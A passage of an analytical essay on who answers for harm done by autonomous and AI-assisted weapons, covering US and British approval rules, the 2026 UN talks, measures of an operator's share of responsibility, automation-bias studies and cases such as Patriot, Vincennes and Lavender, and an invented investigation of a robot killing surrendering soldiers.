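The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level varies with the situation. The rule also does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the original 2012 directive, and the 2023 revision did not add such a requirement.

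The directive instead requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve such a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

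Many weapons don't need this review. The ORIGIN's machine gun doesn't, because a gunner selects every target. A supervised system that shoots down rockets aimed at a base is also exempt, since it attacks only objects. A robot that independently picks out enemy soldiers in a trench would need the review even if an operator could stop it. An under secretary would then be approving in advance the kind of decision a corporal used to make on the spot.

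An army can also avoid the review by changing its instructions to operators instead of the machine. Just Security describes drones from the American company Anduril that could apparently carry out a whole attack alone, but count as semi-autonomous because their operators reportedly confirm each target. If a hard-pressed unit stopped confirming targets, the drones would become autonomous weapons that had not been reviewed. The directive makes senior regional commanders responsible for preventing this.

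Operators can select a "specific target group" as well as a single target, and Just Security describes how this can go wrong. A brigade launches drones at a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and attack something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible, because the commander approved only the original formation and the software selected the new target.

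Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the senior review happens. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or officials had waived the review, which the deputy secretary of defence can do "in cases of urgent military need". CSIS calls the process incredibly rigorous, while Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. Both could be right, because a strict review offers little protection if few weapons go through it.

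On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December there had been no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

Other American policy is moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop instead of in it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe present practice, but the directive does not guarantee it. *Sen. Kelly amendment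 in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly has tried to put a guarantee into law through the annual defence bill.

Britain relies more on legal review and general policy. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence carry out its Article 36 reviews, and in 2022 the ministry ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The term "context-appropriate" leaves about as much to the official who applies it as the American wording does, although the British policy sounds firmer. Ukraine's Defence Ministry registers each new model and authorises it for service, under a procedure it simplified during the war. An investigator can therefore find out which model the army accepted, but not necessarily what its software did on the day of a strike, because crews often change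 their machines.

### Training and rules of engagement

The American directive requires each service to certify that operators have learned what a system can do and how to exercise judgment when using it. A commander can fairly rely on a certificate if the operator trained on the version now in use. If the software has changed since then, the certificate may not cover the current system. An officer who knew about the update but scheduled no new training would then be more at fault than the operator.

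Rules of engagement are orders that set out when soldiers may use force. Suppose one forbids firing within 200 metres of a house unless the unit is under attack. A sergeant can usually tell whether a few stray shots count as an attack, but for software, someone must define "attack" in advance, perhaps as three shots within ten seconds. Whoever chooses that definition takes over part of the sergeant's judgment, and may be a technician who has never read the original order. The general who signed the rule may not know that anyone had to add a definition.

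The directive does settle one problem from the mortar strike. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. So if the mortar moves into the village while the link is down, American drones would have to stop the attack.

### Updates during a war

Updates are the hardest case for this system because each one can make earlier approvals out of date. Under the directive, testers must check every change, and a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The service that wants the update will normally be the first to judge whether the change is substantial, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't.

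The directive also requires testers to confirm that the software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A weapon must be quick to change and well tested after each change. If an update affects how the drone recognises people, testers may have to repeat the trial with the hoes. An army that updates its drones every month has time for an eight-day trial to check for one error in 50, but not for a 150-day trial to check for one in 1,000. Ukrainian robot crews find that good practice goes out of date in about six months, so the result of the longer trial would be nearly useless by the time it ended.

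Testers can save time by using simulations, which the directive encourages, or by limiting a new version to places without civilians until trials are complete. Neither approach covers changes that soldiers make themselves. The Azov Corps modifies nearly all its robots, often by fitting its own cameras, and a new camera can alter what recognition software detects. A soldier who fits one takes on part of the developer's job but doesn't have the developer's test range.

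Soldiers can also die because a review takes too long. If a two-week review delays a robot that would have carried ammunition under fire, soldiers have to carry the ammunition themselves for two more weeks. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, applied this reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Under the memo, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of getting the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

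The memo requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. This improves accountability by leaving a record of who refused and why. But it also gives officials a reason to approve doubtful requests, since a refusal brings immediate scrutiny while the harm from a bad approval may come much later or never. The memo covers only counter-drone weapons, and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* notes that it leaves the rules for using them in operations unchanged. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November, so the memo's details may also have changed.

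A broader programme, Project Agincourt, would move some decisions back towards frontline units by giving them more influence over what the military buys. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the programme's leaders want competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to determine which systems it buys in large numbers. Frontline units know far more than an under secretary about what works in the field, but if combat serves as a test, mistakes that a test range should have caught may kill people before anyone notices them. The commander who agrees to try the weapon then takes on some of the tester's responsibility.

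Someone has to monitor the weapon after deployment, but the GAO found that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would do so continuously for their projects. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. According to UA.News' *GAO*, the department's council on the subject did not meet between the end of 2024 and August 2025. An official can't fairly be held responsible for a fault that appeared after approval if nobody had the job of reporting it.

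### The UN talks in Geneva

International rules have not settled how much human judgment these approvals must protect. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", goes further than the American one by adding "control". This suggests that people must be able to affect what the weapon does, as well as decide sensibly whether to launch it. However, "context-appropriate" still lets each government decide how much control a situation requires.

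The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to turn this work into treaty negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, and about 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

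Early on 21 November, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes that states made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it negatively. For an officer approving a weapon in 2027, Article 36 and the ordinary law of war still apply, and there is still no treaty that specifies how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

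### What suppliers answer for

The people who know most about a weapon's software often work for a private company. Swarmer's developers say that the human operator makes the decision to strike, which places responsibility for the attack on the army. Serhii, the Ukrainian developer who compared such missions to a "kill box", likewise says that whoever assigns the task is responsible for checking for civilians. This view is reasonable for the choice of target, because the company isn't present when it is made, but much less convincing for a fault that the company knew about and the operator did not. A supplier that has seen its software confuse hoes with mortar tubes has a moral duty to warn its customers, whoever gives the order to strike.

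American rules place some of this duty on the people who write the code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI tool writes for them, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to any safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used. An investigator could use this record to find out whether a drone had learned to recognise mortars from pictures taken only in summer.

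A supplier can also try to limit how a customer uses its product. Just Security reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon and the American AI company Anthropic disagreed about several matters, including the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In October, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reported that Anthropic was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to that label.

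Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system soldiers depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but the Council on Foreign Relations writes that many people see part of it as a response to the dispute.

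There is a good military reason to bar a company from switching off its software or changing it secretly. Otherwise, a platoon could lose its software under fire because a company in another country disapproves of the mission. Banning secret changes also makes it easier to establish which version was in use when someone was killed. But if a company can't stop a use it considers dangerous, some responsibility for that use shifts from the company to the government that removed its power to object. The company would still have to answer for building the software badly or hiding what it knew.

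### Fewer soldiers at risk and the decision to fight

Approving a robot may also affect a minister's decision to go to war. Support for a war often falls as soldiers die, which gives elected governments a reason to avoid wars and end those they have started. Critics of military robots argue that governments will find it easier to start or continue a war if they expect to lose machines instead of soldiers. People living where the robots fight would still be in danger.

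One reply is that some countries have no choice but to fight. Ukraine would have had to defend itself against Russia's invasion with or without robots. Another is that a commander who can send a robot down a mined road needs a very good reason to send a soldier instead. Both replies are strong for a country defending itself but weaker for a government deciding whether to attack, because that government can save its soldiers' lives by not attacking.

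Saving lives each month also does not guarantee saving them over a whole war. Suppose an army would lose 100 soldiers a month in a ten-month war, or 1,000 in total. If robots cut losses by 30 percent, the figure in the Ukrainian General Staff's model, the army loses 70 a month and reaches 1,000 deaths after a little over 14 months. If the government fights for longer than that because losses are lower, more soldiers will die than would have died without the robots. If the robots do nothing to protect civilians, civilians are worse off once the war passes ten months. Robots could equally shorten the war, which would benefit both soldiers and civilians.

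The evidence about governments is limited. The closest case may be Libya in 2011, when President Obama's administration told Congress that American operations there did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. The administration's reasons included the absence of ground troops and the low risk of American casualties. This supports the critics, because low risk helped a government avoid a vote. But crewed aircraft flew many of the missions, so the case is more about safety from enemy fire than about robots.

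There is more evidence that robots make commanders willing to try things they would not ask of soldiers, such as the seven attempts to rescue one trapped soldier and the reported attack by 28 armed robots near Lyman. The rescue shows that this willingness can be very good. Neither example shows that a government would start a war because it had robots, and armies have not used ground robots in large numbers for long enough for anyone to know.

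A minister who sends only robots to war has the same duty to justify the killing as one who sends soldiers. But the minister may be held less accountable, because fewer bereaved families at home will demand an explanation, and those abroad cannot vote the minister out. A parliament could compensate by requiring the same debate and vote before armed robots are sent as before troops are.

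## Testing whether the human's approval changes the outcome

Suppose two operators each answer 200 requests to fire in a month and refuse four of them. One examines every target, while the other means to approve whatever the machine recommends but presses the wrong button one time in 50. Both were in the loop for every request and their logs look alike, but only the careful operator protects anyone from the machine's mistakes. To tell them apart, a unit has to find out whether each operator's decisions change what the weapon does for the better.

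### The human share of a decision

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to measure how far a person's decisions depend on anything other than the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Y is the machine's classification, such as "engage" or "hold", and X is the person's decision. H stands for entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an event that is certain to happen has none. H(X) is how uncertain an observer would be about the person's decision without seeing the machine's classification, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The human share is therefore the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains. It is 0 if the person always follows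 the machine's classification, and 1 if the person's decisions are unrelated to it.

Suppose that a machine recommends "engage" for half the objects it sees, and that the operator departs from either answer in 2 percent of cases. The operator also engages half the objects, so H(X) is 1 bit. After seeing the machine's answer, an observer can be 98 percent sure what the operator will do, which leaves this much uncertainty:

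H(X|Y) = −0.98 × log₂(0.98) − 0.02 × log₂(0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits

The operator's share is 0.14 ÷ 1, or 0.14. The share would be 0.47 if the operator departed from the machine in 10 percent of cases, and 0.72 at 20 percent.

The share also depends on how often the machine recommends firing. If it recommends "engage" for only one object in ten, the operator who departs from its recommendations 2 percent of the time has a share of about 0.27 instead of 0.14. The operator behaves the same way, but H(X) falls to about 0.52 bits because an observer can usually guess that the decision will be to hold fire. Comparing an operator on a busy front with one on a quiet front by share alone would therefore be misleading.

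Incomplete logs can also make the score meaningless. If they record only requests to fire, the machine's recommendation is always "engage", so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the operator's decision. Any operator who has refused even one request then scores 1. The logs also need to cover the objects the machine classified as harmless and what the operator did about them.

### Independence, judgment and blame

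An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin for every target gets the maximum score of 1, while an expert can score close to 0. Suppose an expert and a machine each judge 99 percent of targets correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree in about 2 percent of cases (2 × 0.99 × 0.01), which gives the expert a score of 0.14. An operator who obeys the machine but presses the wrong button one time in 50 gets the same score.

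The measure therefore shows how independent a person's decisions are from the machine's, not how good they are. It is an even poorer guide to blame. An operator who knows that the software confuses hoes with mortar tubes but still approves every target at dusk has a share of 0, yet deserves a good deal of blame for a farmer's death.

Even so, the model is useful because it predicts that a person whom an army puts in the loop for reassurance may contribute little to the outcome. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon that classifies targets and an operator who makes the final decision. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator's share falls below 20 percent. At three times as good, it is close to zero, although the operator must still approve each attack. Blaming such an operator for a wrongful attack could make them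 what some writers call a moral crumple zone, a person near the machine who takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented.

These figures are based on the assumption that the operator and the machine each observe something different about the target, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. Douer and Meyer think people have a significant share of responsibility only if they add something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information or better judgment about what to do. The operator's values can matter too, because someone who considers a wrongful attack much worse than the machine's designers did will rely on the machine less, even when it is better at recognising targets.

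Douer and Meyer also conclude that a human on the loop can have the same share of responsibility as a human in the loop, because both can make the same choice with the same information. But their model leaves out time, so it doesn't account for operators who notice a problem too late or have a long queue of requests.

The share is an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular death. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One compares what the operator should have believed given all the information with what they should have believed given only the machine's information and given only their own. It is 0 if the operator's own information made no difference and 1 if the machine's made none. If both sources supported the same conclusion equally strongly, it is 0.5, which is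 fairer to an expert who agrees with a good machine.

The other measure is how reasonable the operator's action was. Suppose an inquiry values hitting an enemy at 1 point, hitting a civilian at −10 and holding fire at 0. If the information indicated a 70 percent chance that the man in the farmyard was an enemy, firing was worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points on average. Holding fire was the better choice and scores 1, while firing scores e^(−2.3), or about 0.10. If the chance was 95 percent, firing was worth 0.45 points on average, more than holding fire, so firing scores 1.

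This method comes closer to judging the operator, but its score looks more exact than it is. Someone has to decide how many enemies one civilian is worth, and the scale of the points is arbitrary. If the inquiry doubled all its points, the best choice would be the same, but the score for firing at 70 percent would drop from 0.10 to 0.01. An inquiry could use the method to set out its reasoning, but it should not treat 0.10 as a measurement of guilt.

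### What people did in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer tested the human share in two experiments, described in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The participants were students at Tel Aviv University, most of them engineers, who played the part of factory inspectors. Each saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items were usually longer, but the two groups overlapped in length, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed how an automatic aid had classified the item. Participants gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

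The first experiment had 60 participants. Half saw groups that overlapped heavily, so without help they could be right about 69 percent of the time. The others saw groups that overlapped less, so they could be right about 87 percent of the time. Everyone did 100 trials with a weak aid, which was right 69 percent of the time, and 100 with a strong aid, which was right 87 percent of the time. The first 50 trials with each aid were for practice. Participants then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

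| Person | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

The model predicted three of the four results fairly well. The exception was the weak judges with the strong aid, who should have followed it almost all the time but contributed nearly four times the predicted share. They overrated their ability and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. A commander who saw only that an operator contributed 46 percent might think the human check was working well, when in this case it was making the results worse.

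The second experiment gave 30 participants with weak judgment two aids that distinguished defective items from intact ones equally well but differed in how readily they raised an alarm. One was set to match the participants' priorities. The other caught 99.6 percent of the defective items but also gave a red light for 65 percent of the intact ones. With the matching aid, the participants' measured share was 0.43, again far above the predicted 0.12. With the other aid, it was 0.85, against a predicted 0.73. Whoever sets a weapon's alarm threshold can therefore change how much its operators contribute, even with the same operators and sensors.

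In both experiments, participants' ratings of their own contribution were close to their measured shares once Douer and Meyer put the two on a common scale. The weak judges with the strong aid therefore also felt that they contributed more than the model predicted. But the ratings depended more on how good participants thought the aid was than on what they had actually contributed. If soldiers are similar, a manufacturer's impressive demonstration could make operators feel less responsible before they approve any targets.

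Sorting rectangles for points is very different from deciding whether to kill someone. The students also learned immediately whether each answer was right, which a drone operator may never find out. The students relied on the aid more when it was better than they were, though less than they should have, and this general pattern is probably the result that carries over best to military decisions.

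Other people may also misjudge an operator's contribution. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) paired 60 engineering students, with one doing a task with an automated aid while the other watched. The watchers gave too little weight to the aid's quality when judging their partners' responsibility. The students doing the task tended to blame bad results more on the aid than on their own limits. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) calculates the human share for a control-room worker and compares it with colleagues' opinions of the worker's responsibility. Douer and Meyer report that managers in a factory control room held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. Officers on an inquiry are in the watcher's position, so they should see the machine's test results before they question its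 operator.

### Patriot, Vincennes and Lavender

The students trusted a good machine too little, but armies worry more about automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. One possible cause of automation bias is that people feel less responsible for a task they share. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, notes that this happens with automatic systems as well as with colleagues.

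The best-known military cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery had poor communications with its headquarters, which had a wider picture of the air traffic. Ten days later Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

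"Automation bias" only partly explains why the crew fired at the Tornado. They accepted a wrong classification, but they had little time and almost no independent information to challenge it with. Those who trained the crew to trust the software and sent the battery into action without good communications had decided much of the outcome before the jet appeared. A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but it would also have been more likely to hold fire against a real missile.

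The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice from a machine, can be worse. Researchers call this tendency "algorithm aversion". In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The crew's independent decision would have raised the human share, even though it was wrong.

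The argument about human review in Gaza concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the army had relied heavily on Lavender in the early weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, officers mostly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

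The Israeli military denied this. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

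If +972 is right, the length of the review was only part of the problem. Suppose the system lists 100 people, ten of whom are not militants, and nine of those ten are men. A reviewer who checks only that each target is a man will remove one mistake and approve the other nine, however long the check takes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the mistakes followed from a risk that senior officers knowingly accepted. Under both accounts, most of the responsibility belongs to the reviewer's superiors, who either designed a check that could not find the errors or decided how many errors to allow.

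### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most of the experimental evidence came from civilians. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tails. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more.

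Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Each participant classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9 percent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

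They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably exaggerates how often people distrusted the AI. The cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 524 trials. The reported total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched a cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

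Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the experiment decided at random whether the advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets could not have known this and reasonably believed the description. In a real unit, a misleading test report could therefore weaken the operator's check as well as the lawyer's.

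Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The evidence is encouraging, but the military participants were cadets, not yet officers, and they were not under fire. In practice rounds without any advice, the cadets had also answered 77 percent of questions correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The experiment could not test errors of omission, which matter most when a human is on the loop.

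*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) shows that the design of a screen can affect whether people feel responsible. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI had blocked all except four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People who had only one action available felt much less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible.

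Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. An army could therefore keep its operators feeling responsible just by adding a second, useless option. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. An operator whose only alternative to firing is to leave the infantry without cover may likewise not see refusing as a useful option.

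Targeting aids are handling far more work. Kahn and colleagues describe the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help find targets. Before 2026, 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets. These figures show a large saving in labour, but not how often officers rejected a target or whether those rejections were right.

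### Checks a unit can run

A unit can test its own operators on the machines and ground they know. The most direct check is to mix false targets, such as a farmer with a hoe or a soldier with his hands up, into the approval requests they receive, with the weapon disconnected for the false ones. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If an operator refuses 29 false targets in a row, the unit can be 95 percent confident that he or she would approve fewer than one in ten of that kind (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047).

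False targets are most useful when the machine is very accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has not seen a mistake for three months may have stopped looking for one. The unit should also test operators with dangers that the machine fails to report, because an operator on the loop has to notice those without an alert. If most operators fail, the fault probably lies with the screen, the workload or the training. A commander who has seen those results and changes nothing is more to blame for the next wrongful attack than the operator who approves it.

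Refusal rates for each operator are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If trials show that one request in 20 is wrong, an operator who answers 200 requests should receive about ten wrong ones. If the operator refuses none, some wrongful attacks have almost certainly gone ahead. An operator who refuses 40 has probably rejected about 30 sound requests. To compare operators fairly, the unit should distribute requests among them at random or give them all the same recorded set. It should not reward a high refusal rate, since an operator can achieve one by refusing at random.

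Review times can show that a check did not happen. If the picture from a second camera takes 12 seconds to load and an operator usually decides in 8, the operator is usually deciding without it. A long review is much weaker evidence that a check did happen, because the operator may have been answering the radio. Average review times can also hide the important cases. An operator who approves obvious tanks in 5 seconds and spends a minute on anyone on foot may be working very well, while one who spends 20 seconds on everything may not be looking closely at anything.

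An operator also needs information that could reveal the machine's mistakes. If both rely on the same thermal camera, a warm tractor engine may mislead them. The unit can test whether a second source, such as a daylight camera or a drone at another angle, helps by showing operators the same false targets with and without it. If they catch two out of ten with the thermal camera alone and eight with both sources, the second source probably improves human control more than another week of training would. If it makes no difference, the unit can use it elsewhere.

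The unit can also ask operators to record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer, as participants did in the aircraft experiment. This takes time and is impractical against an incoming missile, but it shows whether an operator who agrees with the machine reached the same conclusion independently. It also gives an investigator some evidence of what the operator believed at the time.

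The most informative check is to find out what happened after each refusal. In a hypothetical example, two operators each answer 200 requests, ten of which are wrong, and each refuses 20.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests refused | 8 | 1 |
| Sound requests refused | 12 | 19 |
| Wrong requests approved | 2 | 9 |

A and B refuse requests at the same rate, and their human shares could also be the same. But B does no better than someone who refuses every tenth request without looking, since that would also stop about one of the ten wrong attacks. A stopped eight wrong attacks but also 12 sound ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those 12 targets went on to do. In combat the unit may never find out whether a refused target was hostile, so it will need the false targets, where it knows the right answer, to supply some of the missing data.

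The unit should also record whether each refusal stopped the attack. A refusal may fail because the drone has already released its bomb or because a senior officer reverses the decision. If the commander questions operators after every refusal but never after an approval, the operators will soon learn that approving causes them less trouble.

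## Investigating an unlawful killing by a mixed unit

Even a unit that tests its operators carefully may kill someone unlawfully. The following case is invented and involves more autonomy than most real ground robots had in 2026.

At 5 a.m. a captain approves an attack, to end by 7 a.m., on a 600-metre trench. Five tracked robots with machine guns drive in. Their software picks out armed soldiers, gives the operator a 12-second warning and then fires unless the operator stops it. The operator, a corporal in a shelter nine kilometres away, is supervising all five. The manual limits each operator to two of these robots, without explaining why, but the captain is short of operators. Testers had recommended the limit because the software sometimes mistook raised hands for a raised weapon. Their report reached brigade headquarters, but nobody there told the captain about it.

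At 6:12 three enemy soldiers climb out of a dugout with their hands up, having left their rifles inside. A warning appears on the corporal's screen, but he is freeing another robot from barbed wire and does not look at the screen for 25 seconds. By then the robot has killed all three.

### Securing the evidence

Evidence can disappear within hours, because the next mission may overwrite the robot's video and a technician may update its software.

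| Evidence | What it can establish | How an inquiry can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and map | The area, the time limit and any instruction about prisoners | The captain gave part of the order by voice |
| Video and sensor data, including from nearby drones | Whether the men had raised their hands, and for how long | New video overwrites it |
| Software version and settings | Which version selected the men | A technician installs an update |
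| Test reports, legal review and manual | Who knew about the mistakes with raised hands | The files stay with another office or the maker |
| The operator's screen log | What the corporal could see and what else needed his attention | The system records only what the robots did |
| Radio-link record | Whether a command to stop could have arrived | Nobody checks the clocks against each other |
| Bodies, rifles and dugout | Where the weapons lay | Fighting continues, or the enemy retakes the ground |

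The corporal had only 12 seconds to respond. If the robot's clock and the control station's clock differ by 10 seconds, investigators could wrongly conclude from the records that he had 2 seconds, or 22.

The software's log may contain the video it received and its conclusion that the men were armed, but not how it reached that conclusion. Investigators can partly make up for this gap by running the same version on other recordings of people with their hands raised and lowered. If it selects people far more often when their hands are raised, that is good evidence that raised hands led to its conclusion. They can only run this test if someone has kept a copy of that version.

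Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that human decisions under stress are also opaque, and that software can leave a better record than memory does. He also distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did, from accountability. A perfect log of the 12 seconds would explain how the deaths happened but would not establish who should answer for them.

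The type of inquiry also affects what investigators look for. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, describes several types. Some armies assess the results of every attack. Some hold safety investigations after technical failures. Administrative inquiries establish facts and can lead to discipline or a criminal referral, while criminal investigators look for evidence to prosecute. An army could easily treat the three deaths as a technical failure, fix the software and never question the captain. It should start a criminal investigation, because closing one later is much easier than recovering evidence that nobody kept.

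Investigators can then ask these questions in order:

1. Had the men surrendered, and could anyone controlling the robot have seen it?
2. Did a person or the software select them, and who could have stopped the gun?
3. What did the corporal know before it fired, and did he have time to act?
4. What had the captain ordered, and what did the captain know about the software and the corporal's workload?
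5. Who else knew about the mistakes with raised hands, and whom did they tell?
6. What did each of them do after the killing?

Investigators examine the surrender first because soldiers who have not surrendered are normally lawful targets. If they started with the captain, they might find someone to blame before establishing that there was a crime.

### Surrendering to a robot

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and does not then fight or try to escape. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, says that killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The rule is also part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined these treaties. The article does not require a human captor to be present, so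 it protected the three men once their raised hands were clearly visible.

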